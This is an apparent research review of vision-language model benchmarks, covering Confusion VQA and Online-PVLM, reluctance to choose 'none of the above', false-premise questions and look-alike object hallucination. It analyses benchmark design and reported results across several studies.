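On these assumptions, when the answer to an ordinary question depended on which object the model picked, it picked the wrong one about 12% of the time. That rate would explain less than a third of its errors on confusing questions. Most of the remaining errors would need another cause, such as accepting a false premise or avoiding "none of the above".

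The estimate has two weaknesses. The confusing questions may use harder pictures, which would raise the rate of misidentification. Their wording may also affect which object the model picks. A model that finds the doll when asked "left or right?" might pick the box when asked for a brand. That would be a real misidentification, but the question would have caused it, so it would be weak evidence of how the model behaves when a user asks something ordinary.

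### One right answer for every question

Bai and colleagues instruct o1 to write questions that a model can't answer correctly unless it identifies the target. But the same prompt makes "none of the above" the right answer to every question, so a model can score 100% by always choosing it, without looking at a picture. A model that finds the target every time still scores 0% if it never chooses that option.

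The scores between these extremes are ambiguous too. Let q be the probability that the model identifies the target, and s the probability that it chooses "none of the above" once it has done so. If it reaches the right answer in no other way, then

accuracy = q × s.

A score of 57.66% could come from a model that identifies the target 58% of the time and then always answers correctly, or from one that identifies it 88% of the time but chooses "none of the above" in only 66% of those cases. The first model needs to recognize the target better, while the second needs to reject the listed options more often.

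*Robo2VLM* (2025), a set of questions about robot manipulation, supports this concern. It reports that adding a "none of the above" option lowered the performance of all models. It inserts the option at random to try to prevent models from learning a fixed pattern, whereas the pattern in Confusion VQA is fixed.

The answer options also differ between ordinary and confusing questions. The prompt for ordinary questions specifies two options, one of them correct, while the confusing question about the doll has four, ending with "none of the above". If the rest of the benchmark follows these examples, a program could tell the two kinds apart by counting the options. Text-only classifiers exposed a similar weakness in the MM-UPD benchmark.

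A partial remedy would be to add questions of the same form whose right answer is listed. For the doll, "What is the main colour of the sks?" could have four options: pink, the colour of the box, a third colour and "none of the above". A model that always rejected the listed options would fail half of the test. Kim and colleagues go further by matching each wrong option in their benchmark to a particular kind of error.

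Bai and colleagues conclude from the ten-concept experiment that the confusing questions "effectively mitigate" hallucination. A low score can't support this, because it shows that a model made errors, not that the questions reduced them. Perhaps they mean that the questions prevent a model from doing well by guessing from context. The drop from 80.00% to 20.18% without reference images supports that weaker claim for the model they used.

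The table also marks lower accuracy as better, which makes sense only if the aim is to show that the questions are hard. But low accuracy doesn't show that the questions are good, because a wrong answer key would also lower scores.

### Online-PVLM and its score on all questions

Online-PVLM builds on InternVL2.5-8B, an open VLM, and replaces Yo'LLaVA's separate training for each object with a small network that is trained only once. The image encoder V turns each of the n reference images R₁ to Rₙ into features, a normalisation step IN puts the features of every image on the same scale, and the small network, MLP, turns their average into an embedding of the concept:

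z = MLP((1/n) × [IN(V(R₁)) + … + IN(V(Rₙ))]).

The embedding supplies 256 vectors, which replace Yo'LLaVA's 16 learned tokens in the sentence "sks is …". During training, a discriminator also measures the distance d between z and the features of a test picture in hyperbolic space, a curved space in which distances grow rapidly towards the edge. The loss is d² if the picture shows the concept and [max(0, m − d)]² if it doesn't, which draws matching pairs together and pushes the others at least a margin m apart. Bai and colleagues add this loss to the usual one for predicting the answer, and train the language model through LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights.

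They trained on 683 OP-Eval concepts and tested on 608 others. These are the results for questions about one concept:

| Model | Identification | All question answering |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL, not trained on OP-Eval | 57.86% | 89.36% |
| The same, with a description of the target of about 30 words | 73.52% | 91.23% |
| PVIT, an earlier method, with LoRA | 90.59% | 92.65% |
| Online-PVLM | 95.13% | 94.14% |

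The 94.14% combines confusing questions with the two easier kinds, and Bai and colleagues give no separate score for Confusion VQA. That score can be roughly estimated if InternVL was the conventional model in the ten-concept experiment and its scores there, 95.11% and 57.66%, hold for the whole test. Confusing questions would then have to make up about 15% of the items to give InternVL its total of 89.36%. With that share, Online-PVLM could reach 94.14% with any score from about 62% to 100% on the confusing questions, depending on its score on the rest. A score of 62% would be only slightly better than the conventional model's 57.66%.

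Even a high score on confusing questions would be hard to interpret. The test concepts are new to Online-PVLM, but it was trained on the same kinds of question. If the training items include confusing questions, as a split by concept suggests, then its training included many questions where "none of the above" was an option, and by design that option was always correct. The model could learn to choose it whenever it appears. The VSI-Bench experiment showed that training on similar questions can produce a large gain from this kind of shortcut.

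The design of the discriminator gives another reason for doubt. It compares the concept with the whole test picture, which trains the model to tell whether the target is present but doesn't require it to work out which of several objects is the target. The results of adding the components one at a time fit this. The discriminator's loss raised identification accuracy by 1.50 points but question answering by only 0.17. Moving it to hyperbolic space added another 2.17 points to identification and only 0.14 to question answering.

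Bai and colleagues say the curved space captures the meaning of concepts better. *How Hyperbolic Are Hyperbolic Vision-Language Models?* (2026) gives some reason for caution, since it found that curvature in current hyperbolic VLMs doesn't have the geometric effect researchers attribute to it. But that finding concerns other models and doesn't establish what caused the gain in Online-PVLM.

Online-PVLM still makes the kind of mistake that motivated the test. In one published failure, the model captioned a picture of six objects and wrote that the target was on a white shelf "alongside two other hanging caps". According to Bai and colleagues, it mistook the target for one of the hanging objects. They call this a hallucination, but giving the target's name to another object in the picture is a misidentification. They add that cluttered backgrounds and large differences from the reference images,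 for example in lighting or viewpoint, often lead to wrong answers.

### Later work

Few researchers seem to have used Confusion VQA so far. Later researchers who needed a personalisation test have tended to build their own. *Personalize Your Large Vision-language Models With In-context Prompt Tuning* describes existing benchmarks as generally unsuitable for testing several concepts, each with several reference images, on data unlike the training set, and it assembles 200 concepts from other collections and public media.

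*ReCoG* (Yu and Kweon, 2026) mentions Online-PVLM only as related work, but its benchmark, FINGER, addresses one of the gaps in Confusion VQA. One part of FINGER, CUB-Hard, consists of bird species chosen to share as many visual attributes as possible. Yu and Kweon argue that an accurate description of a target can be useless for recognising it. "A dark bird with a streaked breast" may fit several species equally well, while the shape of the bill might separate them.

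The method therefore has a VLM describe in advance how each pair of concepts differs. For a new picture, it selects a few candidates by CLIP similarity, and the VLM uses the stored differences to compare them two at a time. The candidate that wins the most comparisons is the answer. FINGER tests confusion between things that look alike, which the doll and the box do not. But the model has to decide which concept a picture shows, so FINGER doesn't test whether it can pick out the target from other objects in the same scene.

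Xue, Baid and colleagues (2026), in *Personal Visual Context Learning in Large Multimodal Models*, also mention Online-PVLM only in passing. Their experiments suggest a check that would make Confusion VQA more informative. In one task, a model must decide whether a particular object appears in a video. They gave the models either a reference image of the object or a text description that a model had written from that image:

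| Model | No reference | Description | Reference image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 49.06% | 65.59% | 70.99% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 51.08% | 78.33% | 73.26% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 49.32% | 80.55% | 82.21% |

Guessing would score 50%. A description always leaves out some of what the reference image shows, but Gemma did better with the description than with the image, and Gemini did almost as well. Models can evidently have trouble using a reference image even when it contains the necessary information.

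The same could be true of the model that failed 42% of the confusing questions. Rerunning those questions with a written description of the target would help test this. If the model then stopped answering "SONY", its problem would be using the reference images. If it still answered "SONY" after reading that the sks is a pink doll, the question's false premise or its answer options would be a more likely cause than failure to recognise the target.

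## Whether models fail because the right answer is "none of the above"

A model that correctly identifies the doll can still fail the question about its brand if it tends not to choose "none of the above", which is the right answer to every confusing question.

Language models show this reluctance even when there is no image. Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, tested 28 of them on MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects. Accuracy typically fell by 30 to 50% when "none of the above" replaced the right answer, but stayed close to normal when it replaced a wrong one, so the phrase alone did not cause the drop. People have similar trouble. In an experiment the paper cites, students' average score fell from 0.614 to 0.418 when "none of the above" was correct.

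Models can fail to choose "none of the above" even when they know the right answer to the original question. In *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) kept only the questions that a model answered correctly in every order of the options, then replaced the right answer with "none of the above". On the MMLU questions, GPT-4o chose "none of the above" 60.3% of the time and LLaMA 3 8B only 18.3%. The researchers suggest that models look for the least incorrect option without checking whether any option is right. In line with this, GPT-4o accepted 27% of the wrong options from these questions when judging each one separately as true or false.

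### Three kinds of unanswerable question

Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Unsolvable Problem Detection*, built MM-UPD to test whether VLMs notice that a question has no valid answer. They started from MMBench, a general multiple-choice test, and discarded 13% of its questions because the text alone was enough to answer them. They then made the remaining questions unanswerable in three ways:

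- **Missing answer (820 items):** They deleted the right option. A question about the colour of a pink doll would then offer only blue, green and yellow.
- **Unrelated options (919 items):** They swapped in the options from another question, so the colour question might offer Paris, Rome and Madrid.
- **Unrelated image (356 items):** They kept the question and its options but changed the picture, perhaps to an empty road.

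The question about the doll's brand doesn't clearly belong to any of these groups. Its options suit the question, as in the items with a missing answer, but the question doesn't suit the doll, which makes it more like the items with an unrelated image. Unlike a picture of an empty road, though, the picture of the doll includes something a model could answer with, the brand on a box.

Rejecting plausible options is harder than rejecting absurd ones. After Miyai and colleagues trained LLaVA-NeXT-34B on questions whose options were all unrelated to the question, it rejected the options in 96.1% of new questions of that type, but in only 46.7% of questions where the correct answer was missing. When it was trained on questions with the correct answer missing, the rates were 96.4% for unrelated options and 73.9% for missing answers.

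#### Dual accuracy

Each unanswerable item in MM-UPD has an answerable version. For the colour question, that version adds pink to the options. Dual accuracy is the share of pairs in which the model gets both items right. For the colour question, this means choosing pink when it is listed and rejecting the options when it is not.

Suppose there are 100 such pairs, and three models that behave as follows:

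| Model | Answerable items right | Unanswerable items right | Pairs right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the best listed option | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| Always picks "none of the above" | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Sometimes rejects the list | 80 | 40 | 20 to 40 |

The last model correctly rejects 40 items and fails only 20 answerable ones, so it gets both halves of at least 20 pairs right. Averaging the two accuracies would give the second model 50%. Confusion VQA has no answerable twins, so it would score the second model at 100%.

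Dual accuracy doesn't rule out every shortcut. A model could still tell the twins apart by counting the options, and the text-only classifiers described earlier did well on parts of MM-UPD by using such clues.

Miyai and colleagues tried three prompts. One gave no hint that an answer might be missing, one added "none of the above" to the options, and one added an instruction to give that answer if all the options were wrong. Models had to succeed in every rotation of the options. The table shows dual accuracy for the items with a missing answer, next to each model's accuracy on ordinary questions, which sets an approximate ceiling:

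| Model | Ordinary accuracy | No hint | Extra option | Instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 74.4% | 0.6% | 38.8% | 37.1% |
| CogVLM-17B | 71.5% | 0.5% | 39.3% | 3.8% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 84.3% | 53.2% | 29.9% | 55.2% |
| GPT-4V | 80.0% | 49.0% | 50.5% | 56.1% |

These models are old, but LLaVA-NeXT-34B shows why reluctance to choose "none of the above" should be tested separately. Without a hint, it scored 53.2%, and the scoring accepted either a statement that no option was right or the missing answer in the model's own words. When "none of the above" was an option, it rarely chose it. Some of the drop in its score may have another cause, because the prompt with the extra option also told the model to reply with only a letter. With the instruction, CogVLM overused "none of the above", choosing it for most of the ordinary questions too.

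### Removing the right answer from questions about videos

In June 2026, a different team (Wang, Lin and colleagues) ran a similar experiment on videos in *When No Answer Is Correct*. They deleted the right option from questions in two benchmarks, Video-MME and EgoSchema, without changing the video or the question. They measured how often models noticed under three conditions: with "none of the above" as an option, with an instruction that allowed this reply, and with no hint.

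| Model and benchmark | Accuracy on original questions | Extra option | Instruction | No hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, EgoSchema | 72.0% | 60.6% | 52.6% | 1.4% |
| GPT-4o, EgoSchema | 65.6% | 31.0% | 28.0% | 1.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, Video-MME | 68.9% | 33.9% | 43.6% | 2.4% |
| MiMo-VL-7B, Video-MME | 64.3% | 40.9% | 8.8% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, Video-MME | 67.0% | 17.4% | 16.2% | 0.7% |
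| InternVL3.5-8B, Video-MME | 65.3% | 13.6% | 6.5% | 0.0% |

The altered Video-MME questions have four options, so a model that picked at random would choose "none of the above" 25% of the time. Eight of the eleven models tested on these questions chose it less often. Those eight can't just have been unsure and guessing, because random guessing would have scored higher. Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better than the rest, and newer models may do better still.

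The position of "none of the above" made some difference. Wang and colleagues tested Qwen3-VL-8B with it in each of the four positions and shuffled the other options. The model chose it 18.2% of the time when it was first, 27.6% when it was second, 29.6% when it was third and 24.0% when it was last. Even with the option in the best position, the model answered about 70% of the questions wrong. This check covered only one model, and position may affect others more.

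Wang and colleagues also measured confidence, the probability that a model assigns to the option it picks. For six models, they compared this probability before and after deleting the right answer from the options, and the two distributions largely overlapped. "None of the above" usually received a probability near zero, while the chosen wrong option received a high one. A confident "SONY" is therefore poor evidence that a model has mistaken the box for the doll, because models are also confident in wrong options when only the list of options has changed.

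Models were more likely to detect the deletion when they had answered the original question correctly, with odds 2.7 to 5.5 times as high. But the association was weak (a correlation of 0.13 to 0.26), and models still missed most deletions.

More plausible wrong options may make the problem worse. On questions about the order or timing of events, most of the open models rejected all the options even less often than on other questions, and Wang and colleagues found that the wrong options there were closer in meaning to the deleted answer. Greater difficulty can't fully explain this, because Qwen3-VL-8B answered 80.0% of the original questions about perceiving time correctly but rejected all the options only 9.1% of the time when the right answer was deleted. However, questions about order or timing also differ from the rest in other ways, and Wang and colleagues did not test the effect of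 option similarity separately.

Asking the models to check each option against the video before answering raised Qwen3-VL-8B's rate of choosing "none of the above" from 17.4% to 48.2% and InternVL3.5-8B's from 13.6% to 25.7%, while accuracy on the original questions fell by two to three points. Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2025), in the published version of *Unsolvable Problem Detection*, also report that step-by-step reasoning helped, but only for models whose weakness lay in the language model and not in vision. The pictures or videos stayed the same in both cases, so part of the original failure came from how the models used what they had seen.

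### More rejections, but no better judgement

A model can choose "none of the above" more often without getting better at telling when that answer is correct. Ranario, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) measured the two separately in *Open-weight vision-language models remain unreliable for agricultural image understanding across 372 datasets*. They showed eight open VLMs 9,161 pictures of crops, pests, diseases and the like, and asked them to classify each one by choosing from up to four classes, "none of the above" and "I don't know". In 30% of the questions, the true class was not on the list.

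The team also varied how plausible the wrong options were. Plausible options came from the same dataset, such as other diseases of the same crop, while implausible ones came from other datasets, such as a disease of a different crop.

With plausible options, the models picked a wrong class in 31.8% to 60.2% of the questions whose true class was missing. Five of the eight did this more often than they chose "none of the above". Implausible options made every model except MiniCPM-V-4.7 reject the list more often, but they also did so when the true class was there. Since the true class was present in 70% of the questions, most of the extra rejections were wrong. Here are the results for four of the models:

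| Model | List rejected when true class missing: plausible → implausible options | Right when true class listed: plausible → implausible options |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 45.5% → 62.3% | 49.4% → 51.7% |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 62.4% → 76.0% | 43.3% → 45.3% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 52.2% → 66.5% | 31.4% → 29.8% |
| MiniCPM-V-4.7 | 49.6% → 41.3% | 37.1% → 35.5% |

These rejection rates are higher than most of those in the video study. One likely reason is that all eight models reasoned briefly before answering. Brief reasoning also raised the rejection rates of Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5 on videos.

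Ranario and colleagues write the overall accuracy as

accuracy = r × R + (1 − r) × L,

where r is the share of questions whose true class is missing, R is the rate at which the model correctly rejects the list, and L is its accuracy when the true class is listed. With plausible options and r = 0.3, Gemma-4-31B scores about 48% and Ministral-3-14B about 38%. Confusion VQA has the equivalent of r = 1, because its right answer is always "none of the above". At that setting, L drops out of the formula, and Ministral would win by 52.2% to 45.5%, even though it recognises far fewer of the listed classes. Ministral also rejects the list readily when the true class is present. A test that only ever rewards rejection can therefore rank a weaker model above a stronger one.

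Single answers were also unstable. Depending on the model, only 27% to 57% of the questions with plausible options got the same answer in all five orderings of the options. A test of misidentification should ask each question several times with the options in different orders, because a single answer of "SONY" could be an accident.

### Taking the options away

If models answer because they are given a list of options, removing the list should make them abstain more often. *VisionTrap* (Saadat, Aziz and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 1,500 questions about 300 pictures of impossible scenes, hybrids of animals and objects, and fictional or mythological figures. One question shows a mechanical horse and asks what it eats to keep its machinery running. None of the four options is valid, so the model should return 5 to abstain.

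For the questions about fictional figures, removing the four options raised GPT-4o's rate of abstaining from 0.571 to 0.892. GPT-4.1 went from 0.144 to 0.792, Gemini 2.5 Flash from 0.152 to 0.610, and LLaVA from 0.0 to 0.954. Every model's rate also rose in the other two categories.

The prompt could also explain this result, which otherwise looks like strong evidence that the options cause the errors. Even without options, the prompt told the model to write "the option number", and 5 was the only number it defined, so a model that followed the instruction literally would have to abstain. LLaVA appears to have done something like this, since it also abstained on 97.2% of 1,000 ordinary questions that did have answers. Gemini abstained on only about 15% of those, so its increase probably reflects some real judgement. But Saadat and colleagues ran the ordinary questions only without options,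 so their results don't show whether removing the options made any model more selective.

### Pushing a model towards abstaining

The studies so far changed the questions. In November 2026, Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. No*, changed the model's internal state instead. Their method uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits a model's internal vectors into many separate features. The team looked for features that were more active when LLaVA-1.6, a 7-billion-parameter VLM, correctly abstained, and others that were more active when it correctly answered. While the model reads the prompt, the method changes the vector h at each position in one layer to

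h′ = h + g × α × (a − c).

Here a is the sum of the directions for three abstaining features, c is the corresponding sum for three answering features, and α sets the strength. The factor g, which lies between 0 and 1, grows when the input already activates the abstaining features, so that the method interferes less with ordinary questions.

Hasanov and colleagues compared this steering with simpler methods. One adds a fixed bonus to the score of the abstaining option, regardless of the question or picture. Another rejects any answer to which the model gave a low probability. These are the results for MM-UPD's questions with a missing answer:

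| Method | Answerable items right | Unanswerable items right | Dual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 81.1% | 32.3% | 24.6% |
| Steering | 80.4% | 40.9% | 30.2% |
| Fixed bonus | 77.9% | 46.3% | 37.5% |
| Instruction to abstain when evidence is insufficient | 75.7% | 56.1% | 37.7% |
| Rejecting low-probability answers | 61.6% | 78.7% | 41.3% |

Steering preserved ordinary accuracy best but helped less than the simpler methods. On questions with an unrelated image, however, it raised dual accuracy from 53.4% to 57.6%, the highest of any method compared. Hasanov and colleagues conclude that models have no single internal signal for when to abstain. The features that respond to a mismatch between question and image are apparently less useful when the two match and only the correct answer is missing.

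The fixed bonus gives the most direct estimate of the model's bias against "none of the above", because it carries no information about the picture. It can only help when "none of the above" already scored close behind the top answer. If LLaVA-1.6 had chosen "none of the above" every time the right answer was missing, without losing accuracy on answerable items, its dual accuracy would have been 81.1%, or 56.5 points above the starting level. The bonus recovered 12.9 of those points, a little under a quarter. Larger bonuses did no better overall. The largest made the model reject every list with a missing answer, but it also cut accuracy on answerable items to 31.3% and dual accuracy to 16.2%. Most of the shortfall therefore came from the model's failure to distinguish lists that contain the right answer from lists that don't, which a fixed bonus can't correct.

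This estimate is rough because it comes from one small model and the published results for the bonus contain an inconsistency. On the questions with an unrelated image, a small bonus for abstaining seems to reduce correct abstentions from 78.1% to 56.3%, which should be impossible.

Confidence may fall only slightly when the right answer is removed, as Wang and colleagues found, but for LLaVA-1.6 the difference was large enough that rejecting low-probability answers helped.

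### How much of a Confusion VQA failure this could explain

Reluctance to choose "none of the above" could account for all the errors in the ten-concept experiment. A model that always identified the target would still score only 57.66%, the result with the reference images, if it rejected the listed options at that rate. GPT-4o had a similar rate, 60.3%, on exam questions to which it knew the answers, and nearly every model in the video study had a lower one.

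But nobody has measured how often that model avoids "none of the above" on questions about personal objects, and the rates from other tests may not carry over. In most of those tests, a true answer exists but isn't listed. The doll has no brand, so a model has to recognize that the question doesn't apply. This could be easier, because no option is nearly right, or harder, because the box makes one of them look right.

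Reluctance to answer "none of the above" also can't explain the 37-point gain from the reference images. The options were the same with and without the images, so a fixed reluctance would lower both scores without creating a difference between them. The model must have used information about the target from the images when it rejected the listed options.

Training can make models more likely to choose "none of the above", which matters for models trained on this kind of question, as Online-PVLM probably was. Tam and colleagues trained LLaMA 3 8B on exam questions that included the option, sometimes as the right answer and sometimes as a wrong one. The model's accuracy rose from 28.5% to 57.7% when the option was right and fell from 64.1% to 54.7% when it was wrong. Confusion VQA would show only the improvement, because the option is never wrong there.

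Reluctance to choose "none of the above" makes that answer less likely, but it doesn't favour any of the other options, so a clear preference for "SONY" needs a further cause.

That cause could still be something other than misidentification. A model that picks the least incorrect option might choose the only brand name visible in the picture, even if it correctly identifies the sks as the doll and locates the name on the box. A model that mistakes the box for the doll would also answer "SONY", but because that is the right answer for the box.

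## Look-alike objects and false premises: PVFH-Bench

The false premise that the doll has a brand could explain why a model prefers "SONY" to the other wrong answers. A model could also mistake one object for another because they look alike, although a doll and a box hardly do. PVFH-Bench, published in October 2026, tests both causes on the same pictures. Its questions name an object that is absent but resembles one that is present, whereas in Confusion VQA the decoy is in the picture and the target may be too.

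### Leading questions

Psychologists studied false premises long before VLMs existed. In *Leading Questions and the Eyewitness Report*, Loftus (1975) showed 150 students a video of a car accident. She asked half of them how fast a white sports car was going "when it passed the barn", although the video showed no barn. A week later, 17.3% of these students said they had seen a barn, compared with 2.7% of those whose question had not mentioned one.

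The word "barn" alone might have caused this, so Loftus also compared asking about an object with presupposing it. She showed 150 people a film shot from inside a car that hits a baby carriage. One group answered direct questions about things absent from the film, such as "Did you see a school bus in the film?" A second group answered questions that presupposed the same things, such as "Did you see the children getting on the school bus?" A third group answered neither kind. A week later, people reported seeing the absent things 15.6% of the time after direct questions, 29.2% after presupposing questions and 8.4% after neither. Only the presupposing questions had a statistically significant effect.

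One of the five absent things resembled something in the film. A man pushed the carriage, but Loftus asked about a woman pushing it. After a question that presupposed the woman, 54% of people reported seeing her, compared with 26% of those who had not been asked about her. For the other four things, the averages were 23% and 4%. This is only one item, but it suggests that people also make more errors when a false premise resembles something they saw.

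The comparison with VLMs is loose because Loftus tested memory. Dodd noted in a reply to this work that people tend to treat a presupposition as fact when they can't check it, whereas a VLM still has the picture when it answers.

POPE tests VLMs with direct questions about whether an object is present. A false-premise question presupposes an absent object, and the model has to notice this for itself, as *From Routing Signals to Selective Review* (2026) explains. In *HaloQuest*, Wang, Bingham and colleagues (2024) collected 3,002 such questions and used 304 of them for testing. One asks whether a man's earrings are gold or silver when he isn't wearing any. LLaVA handled 2.3% of the test questions correctly, and no open model exceeded 28.4%. Gemini 1.5 Pro reached 80.4% on the pictures without people.

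These models are old, and their scores don't show why they made errors. A model may fail to see that the earrings are missing, or it may see this and answer anyway. *Unveiling the Ignorance of MLLMs* (2024) reported that models often understand a picture but still answer a misleading question about it wrongly. Telling the two cases apart requires asking the model directly about the same object.

### Four questions about one picture

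*PVFH-Bench* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) has such sets of questions for 258 photos from MSCOCO, the collection POPE also uses. For each photo, Qwen3.5-Plus, a large VLM, chose a clearly visible object and a look-alike that was not in the photo. The two had to be different kinds of thing that a person could confuse at a glance, like a lemon and a lime.

In one photo, a person on a bench holds a folded newspaper, and the look-alike is a magazine. The four questions take this form:

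1. **Present object:** "Is the newspaper in the image?" (The right answer is "yes".)
2. **Look-alike, asked directly:** "Is the magazine in the image?" (The right answer is "no".)
3. **Ordinary absent object, presupposed:** a question about the position or size of something that is absent and is not the look-alike.
4. **Look-alike, presupposed:** "Is the magazine mainly in the upper half or the lower half?"

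For the last two, the model should reject the premise. A second model, Qwen3.5-Flash, judged the answers and also accepted a refusal to choose if the reason given was that the object was missing.

The name of the benchmark stands for "premise-induced visual fixation hallucination". Wang and colleagues use this term for an error in which a model fixes on the newspaper, accepts that there is a magazine and then describes it. They tested ten models without step-by-step reasoning, and their results, as percentages of right answers, were:

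| Model | Present object | Look-alike, asked directly | Ordinary absent object, presupposed | Look-alike, presupposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 98.84 | 79.84 | 93.80 | 74.81 |
| Seed-2.0-Lite | 97.29 | 82.56 | 82.95 | 68.60 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 97.67 | 74.03 | 88.37 | 58.14 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 98.45 | 80.62 | 81.40 | 58.14 |
| LLaMA-4-Scout | 93.80 | 82.17 | 86.05 | 51.16 |
| LLaMA-3.2-11B | 98.06 | 76.36 | 86.43 | 46.90 |
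| Seed-2.0-Mini | 97.67 | 79.46 | 76.74 | 44.96 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 98.84 | 67.05 | 60.08 | 28.29 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 94.96 | 75.58 | 44.19 | 18.99 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 96.51 | 62.79 | 19.38 | 1.94 |
| Mean of these ten | 97.21 | 76.05 | 71.94 | 45.19 |
| Published mean | 97.36 | 77.78 | 72.76 | 43.51 |

The published means cover 15 rows because Wang and colleagues also ran five of the ten models in reasoning mode and counted those results as separate rows. The mean of the other ten rows is better for comparing the questions, since it counts each model once.

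The models recognised nearly all the objects that were present, but even when asked directly, they mistook about a quarter of the look-alikes for the objects they resemble. The effect of a false premise varied widely between models. It lowered Qwen3.5-Plus's score on look-alikes by only 5 points, whereas Gemma-3-4B accepted almost every false premise, including most of those about ordinary absent objects.

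### Can the two causes be separated?

Replacing an ordinary absent object with a look-alike lowered the mean score on presupposing questions from 71.9% to 45.2%. Replacing a direct question about a look-alike with a presupposing one lowered it from 76.0% to 45.2%. To find out whether the combination does more damage than the two causes separately, one more score is necessary:

| | Asked directly | Presupposed |
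|---|---|---|
| Ordinary absent object | not tested | 71.9% |
| Look-alike | 76.0% | 45.2% |

Call the missing score D. If the two causes simply added up, the score for presupposed look-alikes would be

76.0 + 71.9 − D = 147.9 − D.

If D were 100%, the expected score would be about 48%. The actual score of 45.2% is less than three points lower, and with only 258 photos that gap could be due to chance. If D were 95%, the expected score would be 53% and the gap about 8 points. The total fall from 95% to 45% would then consist of 19 points from the look-alike alone, 23 from the premise alone and 8 from their combination.

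The answer also depends on how we assume the causes combine. If each one reduced the score by a fixed proportion, a D of 95% would give an expected score of about 58%, and the combination would account for 12 points. Either way, most of the fall would come from the effects each cause has on its own.

#### What else changes with the question

The direct and presupposing questions differ in the answers they offer as well as in the premise. A direct question can be answered "yes" or "no", so the right answer is one of the expected replies. "Upper half or lower half?" offers two wrong answers, and the model has to reject both. Part of the premise effect may therefore come from a tendency to choose one of the options listed. Still, models reject absent objects far more often than they noticed missing answers in the video study, where they almost never did so without a hint.

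The look-alikes differ from the ordinary absent objects in more than appearance. A look-alike such as a magazine belongs on a park bench, but the prompt that produced the ordinary objects asked only for something that was not in the picture. The ordinary objects also come from just 36 categories, compared with 160 for the look-alikes. Context may therefore explain part of the apparent effect of resemblance. *From Routing Signals to Selective Review* describes another kind of benchmark, in which researchers delete an object from a photo and then ask about it. The context still makes the object plausible, but the picture need not contain anything that looks like it.

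#### Checks on the labels and the grading

Qwen3.5-Plus chose the look-alikes and also scored best. If it had mislabelled a magazine as a newspaper, it might have repeated the mistake during the test and gained an advantage. A human annotator checked some of the labels and found that 41 of 43 objects labelled present were present, and 113 of 114 labelled absent were absent. Labelling errors therefore can't explain much of the result.

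The choice of look-alikes could still be biased, because one model selected them as easy to confuse. Other models or people might confuse different objects. The bias doesn't obviously favour Qwen3.5-Plus, though, since three other models did better on direct questions about the look-alikes.

The same annotator graded 200 answers without seeing the automatic grades and agreed with 95.5% of them. Agreement was lowest, at 92%, for presupposed look-alikes. Wang and colleagues then had GPT-5.4-mini, an OpenAI model, regrade the ten models' answers. Qwen3.5-Plus stayed first and most scores barely changed, but Seed-2.0-Lite's score on presupposed look-alikes fell from 68.60% to 54.26%. Its answers often stated that the object was missing and then gave a position anyway, and GPT-5.4-mini graded such answers more strictly.

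Wang and colleagues compare how much the score falls under each of the two judges when a look-alike replaces an ordinary absent object. They report a drop of 29.25 points for the first judge and 27.99 for the second, but the first figure covers all 15 rows and the second only ten. On the same ten rows, the first judge's drop is 26.75 points, so the effect is slightly larger with the second judge.

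### Plausible objects that need not look like anything

*When Prompts Override Vision* (Khayatan, Parekh and colleagues, April 2026) presents a related benchmark, HalluScope, which includes the direct question that PVFH-Bench lacks. For each picture, the researchers choose one present object, one random absent object and one absent object that would fit the scene. In a photo of a baseball game, these are a bat, a statue and a baseball cap. They ask directly about all three, then add a question that presupposes the third, such as "What logo appears on the baseball cap worn by the batter?"

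They find the plausible object from how often things appear together. For two objects a and b, let P(a) be the share of pictures that contain a, and P(a, b) the share that contain both. Their association is

PMI(a, b) = log[P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))],

which is positive when the two appear together more often than chance would predict. The score of an absent object is the sum of its positive associations with everything in the picture. The highest-scoring object becomes the plausible one, once other models have confirmed that it is absent. This selects for context and not for resemblance.

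| Model | Present object | Random absent object | Plausible absent object | Plausible absent object, presupposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 94.9% | 89.2% | 58.5% | 5.9% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 93.3% | 96.6% | 85.3% | 58.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 94.1% | 95.2% | 80.7% | 64.4% |

The two Qwen models correctly rejected random absent objects about 96% of the time, so 95% is a reasonable guess for D. It is only a guess, because the two benchmarks use different models, pictures and objects.

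The scores also support the suspicion about context. In the Qwen models, plausibility lowered accuracy on direct questions by 11 and 15 points, more than half of the estimated 19 points for look-alikes in PVFH-Bench. The false premise lowered it by another 27 and 16 points, compared with 31 in PVFH-Bench. A false premise can therefore cause much of this drop without a look-alike.

In HalluScope, Khayatan and colleagues never presuppose a random object, so their results can't show whether plausibility and false premises make each other worse. Their grading may also be too generous. The judge sees the model's answer and the name of the object, and is told to treat an ambiguous answer as not mentioning the object. If a model answers "What color is the bus?" with just "white", the judge could count that as rejecting the bus.

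Rudman, Golovanevsky and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision–Language Models*, found a similar interaction between a premise and the difficulty of checking it. They overstated the number of objects in a picture, for example by asking for a description of four waterlilies when there were three. Models often corrected the number when it was small but accepted it more often as it grew. Switching off a few attention heads, small parts of the network that pass information between tokens, cut these errors by at least 40%. The difficulty of checking may also explain why a false premise causes extra errors for look-alikes, since a magazine is harder to rule out than something that resembles nothing in the picture.

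### Reasoning makes the errors more common

Wang and colleagues ran five of the ten models both with and without step-by-step reasoning. Averaged over those five models, the results were:

| Question | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Present object | 98.0% | 97.7% |
| Look-alike, asked directly | 79.3% | 81.2% |
| Ordinary absent object, presupposed | 84.7% | 74.4% |
| Look-alike, presupposed | 60.93% | 40.16% |

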